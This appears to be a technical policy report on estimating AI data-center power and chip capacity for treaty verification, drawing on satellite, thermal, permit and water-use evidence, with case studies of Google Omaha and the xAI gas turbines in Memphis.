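The results are all capacities. The cooling overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE. It allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove.

One of the buildings at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. From the image, the model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry counts three gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat removal. The permit figure therefore corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, less than one percent above the model's estimate.

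The match is close, but the permit lists a flow of water, not an amount of heat. The standard conversion from flow to heat assumes that the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius) in the tower. If it cooled by only 5 degrees Fahrenheit, the same flow would carry away half as much heat. The comparison therefore confirms that the model can estimate the towers' nominal capacity, which may differ from the heat they can remove on a given day.

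IT power is harder to estimate than cooling capacity. With an assumed cooling overhead of 1.1, the seven towers could support 191 megawatts of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, lists 79 megawatts for each of the three finished buildings. If 79 megawatts is right, an estimate based on the towers alone would be 2.4 times the building's true IT power, even with an almost perfect figure for its cooling capacity. Google may have installed spare towers so that it can shut some down for repairs, or sized them for hotter chips it plans to install later.

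### From megawatts to chips

No satellite image shows which chips are in a hall. Unless a company has disclosed this, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips the owner was buying, on the assumption that chips go into service about three months after their sale. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, it assumes Nvidia's B200. The number of chips then follows from the IT power:

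number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking inside each server, and the IT overhead covers the other equipment in the hall. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch combines the two into a single factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 500 watts would need 870 watts of IT power.

If the Omaha building held H100s instead of Google's own chips, each would need about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power. The building could hold 54,000 at 79 megawatts, or 132,000 at the 191 megawatts its towers might support.

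The choice of chip can matter even more. To compare sites with different hardware, Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. The table lists how much each building adds to Epoch AI's running total for Omaha. The last two buildings are projections based on cleared land.

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
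|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Five buildings with the same power capacity differ tenfold in estimated computing, entirely because of assumptions about which chips Google will have at each date. Google could also replace the chips in Building 1 with newer ones. If the new chips used no more power, the roof and yard could look the same in later images. A verifier therefore needs other evidence to identify the type of chip.

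### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI says that four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4, so a site that it puts at 100 megawatts of IT power probably has between 71 and 140. The error could in principle be larger, because manufacturers' specifications suggest that the actual cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the host runs the equipment. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, attributes this range to fan speed. The speed a fan was designed to run at can't be seen in a photograph, although its width can.

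Epoch's researchers haven't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where they obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where they had only another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. However, the researchers had adjusted the model after seeing the reference data, which makes these tests weaker, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. A better test would be to publish estimates for a dozen new sites before obtaining the true figures.

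Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When the researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat per fan, and the model returned an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. At an ordinary site, an estimate twice the correct value might have looked plausible and stayed in the database.

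Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside to count, although one can house tens of thousands of Trainiums, the company's own AI chips. Epoch's model doesn't cover these buildings, which is a serious gap because Amazon owns the site with the most IT power in Epoch AI's database, 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, Indiana. The distinctive design helped the researchers recognize Amazon's buildings in Mississippi, but it also means they can't measure the cooling. They expect such designs to become less practical as companies pack more power into each hall. But a host trying to frustrate a verifier might pay extra for indoor cooling, or set up fans it doesn't need.

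The appearance of data centers is also changing, and a few years ago most analysts would not have expected to find one in a tent. Cleanview, a company that sells a data-center tracker, describes three designs on Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio: older cloud buildings, newer ones for AI, and tents that run on off-grid gas turbines.

When the cooling equipment doesn't give a useful estimate of a site's power capacity, an analyst can look at the substations. At Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, the cooling model gives a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The city's utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one large substation there. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a third substation of about the same size could supply another 150 megawatts, and the utility's announcement of the expansion gave the same figure. In images taken before the roof goes on, the foundations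 may also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

### What permits add

In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. The application lists the number of generators and the power of each, and often includes the address, the owner and a site plan. Gas turbines need a permit too. Cooling towers can appear in the same documents because they release fine droplets. The sources for Epoch AI's Omaha entry include a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers.

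Hosts often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so total generator capacity is a useful estimate of peak facility power. A permit listing 60 generators of 3 megawatts each would imply 180 megawatts, about right for the site with 100,000 H100s in the earlier example. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites. A likely reason is that a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut, whereas customers notice at once if inference stops. If the host backed up only a third of the example site's load, the permit would list 20 generators, and a verifier relying on it would estimate peak power at only 60 megawatts.

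Permits also describe plans, which companies change. Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025, even though the phase had its permits and schedule. The host writes the permit application itself. It has some reason to be accurate, because it isn't allowed to run generators the permit doesn't list, but the regulator may not check until someone complains.

At Colossus, aerial and satellite images supplied that check. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024. Photographs taken from a chartered plane in spring 2025 showed 35, which the federation calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The images made it possible to compare the number of turbines with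 the permit without the company's help, but counting them could not establish how many were running, or for how long.

### Two announcements and what the pictures showed

In October 2024, Khazna, a data-center company in the UAE, announced that work had begun on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation of American Scientists compared this and later announcements with satellite images, which supported the October announcement. A free image with 10-meter resolution, taken the day before the announcement, showed the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image taken a month later showed that the line was a road under construction.

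On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the eastern part of the site was still bare ground. That image alone doesn't disprove the claim, because it was taken 18 days earlier. But an image from 22 August shows that the steelwork was still at best nearly finished, with none at the eastern end of the hall. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but on the ordinary meaning the claim was false.

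The company first promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, although most take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. By April 2025, it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026, which fits the images much better.

In April 2026, Fermi America, the developer of a Texas project called Matador, said on its website that it had completed the first stage of construction. Cleanview looked at satellite images and found that no data-center building had begun to rise. The images showed no progress from month to month. "First stage" is vague and might cover clearing and leveling the land, but it would have misled an investor who took it to mean a building. The satellite images were enough to correct that mistake.

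Both companies claimed more than they had built, as businesses often do to attract investors or customers. A host breaking an agreement would instead build more than it declared. The same method works in that case, because a new hall takes a year or more to build and is hard to conceal before the roof is on. The turbines at Colossus are a closer example of what a verifier would look for.

### Can a picture show that a building is in use?

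Construction usually stops shortly before a data center opens, and images show much less change after that. Analysts can instead estimate the opening date from when construction appears finished. In Omaha, Epoch AI counted Building 1 as operational in April 2024 because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five. It dated Building 2's opening to November 2024, eight months after the roof was complete. It confirmed in March 2025 that there was no obvious construction, and recorded in April that it was confident the building was operating. These dates are reasonable guesses about when a company would start using an expensive building, but they aren't based on any sign of computing.

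Researchers sometimes use company statements to fill in what images can't show. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's researchers counted 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips as operating at xAI's newer site, Colossus 2. They based this on turbines that looked connected, the lack of construction around them, and earlier posts by Elon Musk, who runs xAI. This is reasonable for a public database, but a verifier couldn't rely on Musk's posts because they are the kind of claim it is supposed to check.

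Spinning fans are the best direct evidence in an ordinary image. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each color, leaving colored fringes around the fan. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats fringes on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating. In Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville*, only a few fans on one building had fringes, and construction equipment was still on the site. Epoch recorded no IT power there, presumably because builders also run fans to test them. Even a roof full of spinning fans is weak evidence of the size of the load, since a host can run all of them slowly or half of them fast. The image also shows only a single moment, and a host that knew when the satellite would pass could adjust the fans for it.

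Researchers disagree about these limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellite images were very useful for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to determine from a picture. The federation replies that images can't show chips but do let outsiders independently check visible equipment and construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

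The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the federation also says that images are poorly suited to following a site's operations once it is built. Heim and Pilz still seem right to doubt that images can show the type of chip, as the Omaha table shows. The number of chips is no easier to get from a picture alone, because it depends on the type. Their doubt about power still applies to how much the host uses, but less to the site's capacity. Epoch AI's model, published a year after they wrote, can often estimate that capacity to within a factor of 1.4, enough to tell a 50-megawatt site from a 200-megawatt one.

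Epoch AI puts the facility power capacity of the 96 sites in its database at 19.6 gigawatts and says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. That would be 11.8 to 15.7 gigawatts, a range equal to the capacity of roughly twenty sites like the one in the example. For any single site the range is wider as a share of capacity, because a host under an agreement might leave a finished hall idle for months and then fill it with work in a week. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking a host's claim that it has cut the power to its chips by measuring the site's power draw, finding out about its on-site generation, and perhaps using thermal imaging, which records the heat that a building gives off.

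## Can thermal images show whether a site is running, and how hard?

Ordinary images can show that a host has finished a building, but they show little about what happens inside it afterwards. Thermal images might show more. Every surface emits more infrared radiation as it warms. A thermal sensor records that radiation instead of reflected sunlight, so it works at night and can distinguish a warm cooling unit from a cold one that looks the same in a photograph.

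A thermal image can show that a data center is running, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many megawatts the site uses. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, but only about one percent of that heat leaves as extra surface radiation that a thermal image can detect.

### From radiation to temperature

Surfaces near 300 kelvin (27 °C) emit most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers (millionths of a meter), roughly twenty times that of visible light. *A Framework for Automated Multi-Source Satellite Data Analytics and LLM-Based Report Generation* (2026) describes software that processes thermal data from Landsat, a series of American government satellites. The software converts the sensor's raw numbers into radiance, the strength of the radiation arriving at the top of the atmosphere. From the radiance it calculates a brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which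 a perfect emitter would give off that much radiation. Corrections for the surface and the air then convert this to the actual surface temperature.

The correction for the surface depends on its emissivity, the radiation it gives off as a share of what a perfect emitter would at the same temperature. Concrete, water and most paints have an emissivity above 0.9. Bare metal can have an emissivity below 0.3, so it mostly reflects the cold sky and looks much colder than it is. At a wavelength of 11 micrometers, a one percent error in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by about 0.7 degrees.

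Water vapor in the air absorbs some of the radiation on its way up and emits some of its own. To correct for this, several satellites measure at both 11 and 12 micrometers. Vapor absorbs the two wavelengths by different amounts, so the difference between the readings indicates how large the correction should be.

A thermal image shows the temperature of the surfaces facing the sensor. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) criticizes city heat maps for using surface temperature to indicate the heat people feel, which also depends on the air around them. Data centers pose a similar problem because air carries away most of their heat.

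### Where the other 99 percent goes

The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that each square meter of a surface radiates:

radiated power = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. One extra degree adds 4 × ε × σ × T³, which at 300 kelvin is about 6 watts per square meter for a surface that emits almost perfectly.

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and has 10,000 square meters of cooling equipment visible from above. If the equipment is 10 degrees warmer when the site is running, it radiates an extra 64 watts per square meter, or 0.64 megawatts. A 50,000-square-meter roof that is one degree warmer adds another 0.3 megawatts. This extra radiation totals just under one percent of the site's heat. To radiate all 100 megawatts, the cooling equipment would have to be at about 380 °C.

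The remaining 99 megawatts leave in moving air or water vapor. Fans can carry off 100 megawatts by blowing 10,000 kilograms of air a second through the equipment and warming it by 10 degrees. Satellite sensors barely register this air because, to image the ground, they use wavelengths at which air is nearly transparent, and warm air is about as transparent as cold. Cooling towers are even harder to judge because they lose most of their heat by evaporation, and on a hot, dry day their wet surfaces can be cooler than the surrounding air.

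### Running is easier to detect than megawatts

To detect that a site is running, an analyst needs only a contrast that is larger than the errors. Ten degrees is a large contrast when the emissivity and the atmosphere introduce errors of a degree or two. To estimate power, the analyst also has to know how temperature depends on load, and the host controls that relationship:

heat removed = air flow × heat capacity of air × temperature rise

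A 10-degree rise in air temperature means 100 megawatts of heat if 10,000 kilograms of air flow through each second, but 50 megawatts if the flow is half that. This ambiguity will often arise even with an honest host, because cooling systems commonly slow their fans when the load falls, which keeps temperatures roughly steady.

The number of warm units is not necessarily a better guide to load than their temperature, because an efficient host may keep every unit warm at half load. Running all the fans at half speed moves as much air as running half of them at full speed, but uses about a quarter of the electricity.

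Transformers may be more informative. A transformer's losses have a constant part and a part that grows with the square of the load. If one loses 0.1 megawatts when idle and 0.5 at full load, it loses 0.2 at half load, so going from full to half load cuts its excess temperature by more than half. The oil inside also takes hours to warm or cool, so a host couldn't disguise a busy day by pausing its servers for the few minutes when a satellite is overhead. However, transformers have their own cooling fans, and the idea would need testing against metered sites.

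A host that wants to mislead the verifier can also heat the surfaces directly. In light wind with its fans off, the cooling equipment in the example could plausibly lose 16 watts per square meter for each degree of excess temperature. At that rate, 1.6 megawatts of electric heaters would keep it 10 degrees too warm, so an idle site could look busy using less than two percent of the power a busy site would draw. To hide activity instead, a host could put a canopy over the cooling units, which could block the view from above while the hot air escapes at the sides.

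### Landsat, HotSat-2 and the size of a pixel

Most thermal satellites have pixels much larger than a cooling unit.

| Sensor | Pixel width | Wavelengths (micrometers) | How often it can image a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIIRS (US weather satellites) | 375 m | 3.7 and 11.5 | at least twice a day |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 10.6 to 12.5 | every 8 days between them |
| ECOSTRESS (International Space Station) | about 70 m | 8 to 12.5 | every few days, at varying hours |
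| SDGSAT-1 (China) | 30 m | 8 to 12.5 | about every 11 days |
| HotSat-2 (commercial) | 3.5 m | 3.7 to 5 | on order, nearly daily at best |

One Landsat pixel covers 10,000 square meters, the same area as the cooling equipment in the example. If the equipment filled one pixel exactly, that pixel would read 10 degrees warmer. If it were split evenly where four pixels meet, each would read only about 2.5 degrees warmer. A smaller site with 1,000 square meters of equipment would raise a pixel by one degree at most, which a change in the weather could easily hide. The finer 30-meter grid used for Landsat's thermal files adds no detail, though people often describe the files as 30-meter data.

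Satellites can detect very hot objects even with large pixels. *Wildfire Propagation Modeling using Satellite-Derived Parameters and Generalized Elliptical Frames* (2025) describes how satellites locate fires by their abnormally high surface temperatures, and one of the instruments it lists has pixels a kilometer wide. A data center's roof is only a few degrees warmer than its neighbors, so detecting it requires a much sharper image.

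HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, takes the sharpest images of the five. One Landsat pixel covers the same area as more than 800 of its pixels. According to SatNews (2026), it began commercial operations on 29 June and records day and night, including videos of up to 60 seconds. An analyst could use it to tell apart rows of chillers or neighboring gas turbines, but a single small fan is far too small for it to resolve.

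The satellite works in the mid-wave infrared, at shorter wavelengths than Landsat's thermal sensor, so very hot objects stand out more. A surface at 430 °C emits about 950 times as much radiation at 4 micrometers as one at 27 °C, but only about 14 times as much at 11 micrometers. By day, a pale surface can reflect about as much sunlight at 4 micrometers as it emits, so night images are easier to interpret.

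Even a minute of video could not reveal the rhythm of a training run. The 23-megawatt swing at the site with 100,000 H100s would add about 12 megajoules of heat in half a second. If the cooling loop holds 1,000 cubic meters of water, that heat would warm the water by about three thousandths of a degree.

### SatVu's claims

SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) is for investors who want to know when a site has really opened. The company says its images can detect the start of operation days or weeks before it is announced, and can show when only part of a supposedly finished campus is drawing power. It also says that the thermal signature changes with workload. All three claims are physically plausible, but the third is much less useful unless someone has measured how much the signature changes. The article gives no error rates and no comparison with metered power.

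One example is a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, which SatVu (2025) released in December 2025 and described as showing near-real-time activity. But Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, took the image before its camera failed. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* lists that satellite as operational from June to December 2023, so the image was at least about two years old when it was released. It shows which equipment was warm at one moment, at a site that does no AI work.

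A newer example has a similar weakness. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) says that HotSat-2 captured activity at a Cuban refinery on 25 April, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. SatVu published this on 7 May, so outsiders can't tell whether its analysts would have reached the same conclusion without the announcement.

Independent tests on data centers are hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists expects thermal images with 3.5-meter resolution to show heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but lists this as a subject for future research. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help decide when a site has become operational, but does not calculate megawatts from the heat. A proper test would involve taking images of perhaps twenty sites at different loads, having analysts estimate each load without seeing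 the records, and comparing the estimates with meter readings. A few cooperative hosts could supply the readings, and the test would not be very expensive.

SatVu also can't watch a site continuously. It plans to launch HotSat-3 later in 2026, but the 20 daily observations it advertises depend on a fleet of ten satellites, according to Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*. SatNews estimates that the full fleet is two to three years away. A government outside the Western alliance might object to relying on SatVu because it has money from the NATO Innovation Fund. Western governments would have a similar objection to SDGSAT-1, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

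### Cloud, sun, wind and the need for a baseline

Cloud interferes with thermal imaging, so SatVu's claim that its monitoring works "regardless of weather" cannot be true when it is cloudy. Alfouly (2026) explains in *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* that droplets and ice crystals absorb the radiation from the ground and emit their own at the lower temperature of the cloud top, so the sensor measures the cloud instead. Thick cloud makes the reading obviously invalid, but thin cloud is more troublesome because it only partly weakens the signal and makes the surface seem somewhat cooler than it is. A cloud's shadow also cools the surface itself, and either effect can make a running site look idle.

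Sunlight has the opposite effect on readings. A pale roof that absorbs 30 percent of strong midday sun takes in about 300 watts per square meter, or 15 megawatts over the 50,000 square meters in the example. Heat from the servers below is probably small by comparison. Landsat normally passes in mid-morning, when the sun is already heating roofs unevenly according to their color and slope. The best time for an image is shortly before dawn, after the roof has lost most of the previous day's heat.

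Wind changes the reading even when the load stays the same. Suppose each square meter of a housing receives 160 watts from the machinery inside. If, in light wind, each square meter loses 16 watts for every degree the housing is warmer than the air, the housing stays 10 degrees warmer than the air. If a strong wind raises the loss to 36 watts per degree, the difference shrinks to 4.4 degrees. An analyst who ignored the wind might conclude that the host had cut its load by more than half.

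An analyst can therefore learn very little from a single temperature. The analyst needs a baseline, preferably images of the same site when it was idle, taken at the same hour and season. Comparing the site with a similar building nearby can help cancel out the effect of the weather. If a data hall's roof was half a degree warmer than a neighboring warehouse's before the hall opened and is three and a half degrees warmer now, the extra three degrees probably come from heat inside the hall.

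Landsat's free archive goes back decades, so it can supply a coarse baseline for almost any site. HotSat-2's images are sharper, but its archive begins in 2026. If a site was already busy by then, the verifier would have no sharp image of it idle unless the host agreed to shut it down for a night.

### The turbines in Memphis

The best-documented use of thermal images at an AI site concerns the 35 gas turbines at Colossus. The Southern Environmental Law Center announced their discovery in April 2025, and its *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* puts their combined capacity at 422 megawatts, almost the same as that of a gas power plant in nearby Brownsville.

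The group said that xAI was using all 35, but the aerial photographs alone could not establish this. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, disputed the claim. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," he said, according to the Taipei Times (2025), adding that the site was storing the rest. Fifteen was also the number in xAI's pending permit application.

The law center then obtained thermal images, which showed 33 turbines giving off significant heat. It concluded that all 33 were probably in use. A turbine that shut down an hour earlier may still be warm, so the images don't prove that all of them were running at that moment. But a cooling turbine must have run recently, and a turbine in storage would be about as warm as the ground around it. The images therefore contradict the mayor's statement, at least for the time when they were taken.

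Turbines are far easier to judge from thermal images than servers. Each of these turbines could generate about 12 megawatts. At 35 percent efficiency, it would release another 22 megawatts as heat, most of it in exhaust gas at several hundred degrees that passes through one stack. A running turbine's stack is therefore much hotter than an idle one's, and the analyst only has to count the hot stacks.

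The turbine count gives only an upper limit on how much power the site was generating itself, because turbines emit hot gas at part load too. If the turbines were of equal size, 33 could generate up to 398 megawatts and 15 up to 181, so a verifier who believed the mayor would have set that limit at less than half its correct value.

xAI, the mayor and the county health department did not answer the newspaper's requests for comment. At a later webinar that Willison (2025) quotes, a speaker named Lynn argued that xAI needed no permits for the 35 turbines, because the rules allow temporary sources to stay for up to 364 days. That is a defense of running them, and it leaves the count of 33 unchallenged. Residents meanwhile received an anonymous flier about "those 15 xAI turbines". In June they got a mailer in which the local chamber of commerce, as ProPublica reports, assured them that the company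 was complying fully with all regulations.

Sources disagree about whether xAI had permission for 15 turbines in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists writes that it did, but the Taipei Times reports that the application for 15 was still pending in April 2025 and that both the county health department and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they had issued no permits. The newspaper's account fits the law center's and seems more likely to be right.

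The evidence had a limited effect. County officials maintained that the turbines needed no permit. According to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, xAI removed the extra turbines only after it received approval for 15 in July, later than the federation's account suggests.

The Memphis evidence is weak partly because it came from a party to the dispute and no public operating records exist to check it against. A later case is stronger in this respect. In late January 2026, the newsroom Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that several experts examined the footage and that it showed 15 of the site's 27 turbines operating without permits. Public records showed that xAI had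 used 18 of them since November. The two figures are compatible, since a site may use 18 turbines over three months and 15 on a given day. But comparing them doesn't measure how accurate the thermal images are, because the records don't list which turbines ran during the flight.

xAI again did not comment. The state regulator replied that the turbines "currently operating" in Southaven were portable units on trailers and therefore exempt, an interpretation that the EPA had rejected in a ruling on 15 January. It thereby confirmed that some turbines were running, even though it disagreed about the law.

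### Warm water from reactors and submerged servers

If a host discharges its heat into open water, a thermal sensor may pick up the warmed surface. Nuclear power stations discharge heat this way on a much larger scale. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a 2006 study by Ahn and colleagues that used Landsat and weather-satellite images to follow the warm water from South Korea's Younggwang station for up to 100 kilometers. The plume was evidence that reactors were operating, but it does not show how reliably an analyst could tell a running reactor from an idle one, and the 2026 paper gives no error rate for that judgment.

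The comparison also flatters the method. Younggwang can generate about 5,900 megawatts of electricity. Since a nuclear station converts only about a third of its heat, it releases roughly 12,000 megawatts into the sea, and it does so at the surface from a concentrated outlet. Teague and colleagues consider a data center of 150 to 200 megawatts on the seabed, about 35 meters down. They estimate how much it would warm the water flowing past:

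temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of a cubic meter of water × current speed × width × mixing depth)

In a case chosen to make detection easy, a site releases 200 megawatts of heat into a band of seawater 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep. A current of 0.17 meters a second carries 170 cubic meters of water through the band each second, and the heat warms it by 0.3 degrees. Sea-surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees even in the steadier ocean basins. A faster current would make the warming smaller than this variation and hide the site, and coastal currents are usually much faster.

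By contrast, in a calm lake where the water drifts at half a centimeter a second, 150 megawatts of heat spread over a width of 300 meters would raise the temperature by 0.7 degrees if it mixed through the full depth of 35 meters. In summer, when the warm upper layer hardly mixes with the water below, the rise could reach 2.4 degrees. Teague and colleagues conclude that thermal detection is unlikely to work outside shallow, calm water.

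They also doubt that HotSat-2 would help, because it lacks the 11- and 12-micrometer channels that sensors use to measure absolute sea temperature. A verifier looking for a warm patch next to cooler water may not need the absolute temperature, so this objection seems weaker for a visible outlet than for heat that has spread through the sea. A data center on land that discharges warm water through a pipe has such an outlet, as Younggwang does, but the site with 100,000 H100s would release only about one seventieth as much heat as Younggwang.

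## What do cooling water and rejected heat reveal?

The heat in warm water piped out of a data center is hard to estimate from satellites, but a flow meter and two thermometers could measure it to within a few percent. Most sites release their heat into the air instead, many by evaporating water. The host usually buys that water from a utility, which meters it, so a verifier can try to estimate the heat from the water bill and the electricity use from the heat.

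### Heat as a check on electricity

The heat leaving a site matches the electricity entering it only on average, because the cooling system can store some of the heat. If 1,000 cubic meters of water in the pipes warms by 10 degrees, it absorbs about 12 megawatt-hours of heat, which a 100-megawatt site produces in seven minutes. Some sites chill tanks of water at night and use the water for cooling in the afternoon, which can delay the release of heat by hours. Over a full day, the heat stored and the heat released mostly balance.

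Heat is a useful check on the utility's meter because it doesn't depend on where the electricity came from. The site in the earlier example generated 54 of its 174 megawatts with its own gas turbines, but it still had to get rid of about 174 megawatts of heat, in addition to the heat in the turbines' exhaust.

The heat that passes through the cooling system is normally between IT power and facility power. It is more than IT power because it includes heat from pumps and chillers, and less than facility power because transformers in the yard lose heat directly to the air. At a site that draws 100 megawatts with a PUE of 1.2, the cooling system would carry between 83 and 100 megawatts of heat.

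### Which cooling systems use water

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes up to three loops that remove heat from a data center. The first carries heat away from the servers in air or liquid. The second, often filled with chilled water, carries it out of the data hall, and the third releases it outdoors. A chiller may sit between the second and third loops for times when the outdoor equipment can't cool the water enough alone. The first two loops normally use little water, so the water signal depends mainly on the outdoor equipment.

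An open cooling tower sprays warm water into a stream of air, where some of it evaporates and the rest returns cooler. A closed-circuit tower keeps the working fluid inside pipes and sprays separate water over them, so it also evaporates water. A dry cooler blows air across the pipes and evaporates none. Some dry coolers have adiabatic assistance, spraying water into the incoming air to cool it on hot days. Once-through systems take water from a river, a lake or the sea, warm it and return all of it.

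Companies often describe their cooling as "closed-loop", but this may refer only to the pipes at the servers. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in Indiana with a closed loop that recirculates the same water. The campus has still reserved 8 million gallons (30 million liters) a day from the local water system to evaporate outdoors in the hottest weather.

### From evaporated water to megawatts

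Evaporating a kilogram of water, or one liter, takes about 2.43 megajoules at ordinary cooling-tower temperatures. A kilowatt-hour of heat is 3.6 megajoules, so it can evaporate about 1.5 liters. A site that releases 100 megawatts of heat gives off 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. If evaporation carries all of it away, the towers lose about 3.6 million liters of water a day, nearly a million gallons.

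The utility has to supply more than that. Evaporation leaves the dissolved minerals behind, and if they built up they would coat the equipment, so the host drains some of the water and replaces it. The total supply that replaces both losses is called make-up water. Because the minerals that enter must also leave, the amount depends on R, the concentration of dissolved solids in the discharged water divided by that in the supplied water:

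make-up water = evaporation × R ÷ (R − 1)

discharge = make-up water ÷ R

With R at 4, the 100-megawatt site needs 4.8 million liters of water a day and discharges 1.2 million. A verifier who knew only that the site was supplied with 4.8 million liters a day and that R was between 3 and 6 would estimate the heat at 89 to 111 megawatts, assuming evaporation carried all of it.

A meter on the discharge removes this uncertainty, because evaporation is then supply minus discharge. The sewer company can also check the meters by testing a sample of the discharged water. If the meters show four times as much water entering as leaving, the discharged water should be four times as concentrated as the supply. Han and colleagues estimate that American data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they take in, which corresponds to an R of 4.

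### Weather and changes of cooling mode

The heat carried away by evaporation rarely equals the total heat released, because the air passing through a tower also warms or cools. The table covers three kinds of day for towers that release 100 megawatts, assuming the air leaves fully humid. The last column shows what a verifier would infer by always assuming 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour.

| Outside air | Air leaving the tower | Liters evaporated per kWh of heat | Million liters a day | Inferred heat |
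|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C, 15% humidity | 30 °C | 1.7 | 4.1 | 113 MW |
| 25 °C, 70% humidity | 32 °C | 1.2 | 2.9 | 80 MW |
| 0 °C, 80% humidity | 20 °C | 0.85 | 2.0 | 57 MW |

On the hot, dry day, the air leaves cooler than it came in, so the water is cooling the air as well as the servers. On the freezing day, warm air carries away more than 40 percent of the heat. A verifier can correct for much of this weather effect with public records. The temperature of the outgoing air is harder to know, but on the freezing day an error of five degrees changes the result by only about 6 percent.

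Changes in cooling mode are a much bigger problem. Han and colleagues report that systems with evaporative assistance typically use it for only 5 to 15 percent of the year. For the other ten months or more, metered water use is close to zero whether the servers are busy or idle. Even peak water use is hard to interpret, because 100 megawatts of IT power generally needs a reserved supply of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, depending on the climate and the design.

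The host may also be able to reduce its water use by using more electricity. According to company disclosures cited by Han and colleagues, water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. If a host switched off its cooling towers and ran dry coolers and chillers instead, it would use less water and more electricity for the same computing. A verifier who saw only the water bill might think the site had shut down.

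Water records work best at a site that cools itself only with cooling towers. If the records suggest that such a site evaporates 3.6 million liters a day, even the hot-day figure of 1.7 liters per kilowatt-hour implies about 88 megawatts of heat. A host that claimed to be using 40 megawatts would have to explain the extra water. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a leak or irrigation, but the verifier could check it.

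### Who keeps the water records

A water utility's meter records the volume supplied, usually to within about 2 percent for large meters. Utilities often read these meters monthly, though newer ones can report hourly. A data center with storage tanks can use water some time after buying it. Few American data centers have their own wells, so a host is less likely to bypass the water meter than the electricity meter. Only 12 million of the 5,637 million liters that Meta withdrew in 2024 came from groundwater, according to Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025).

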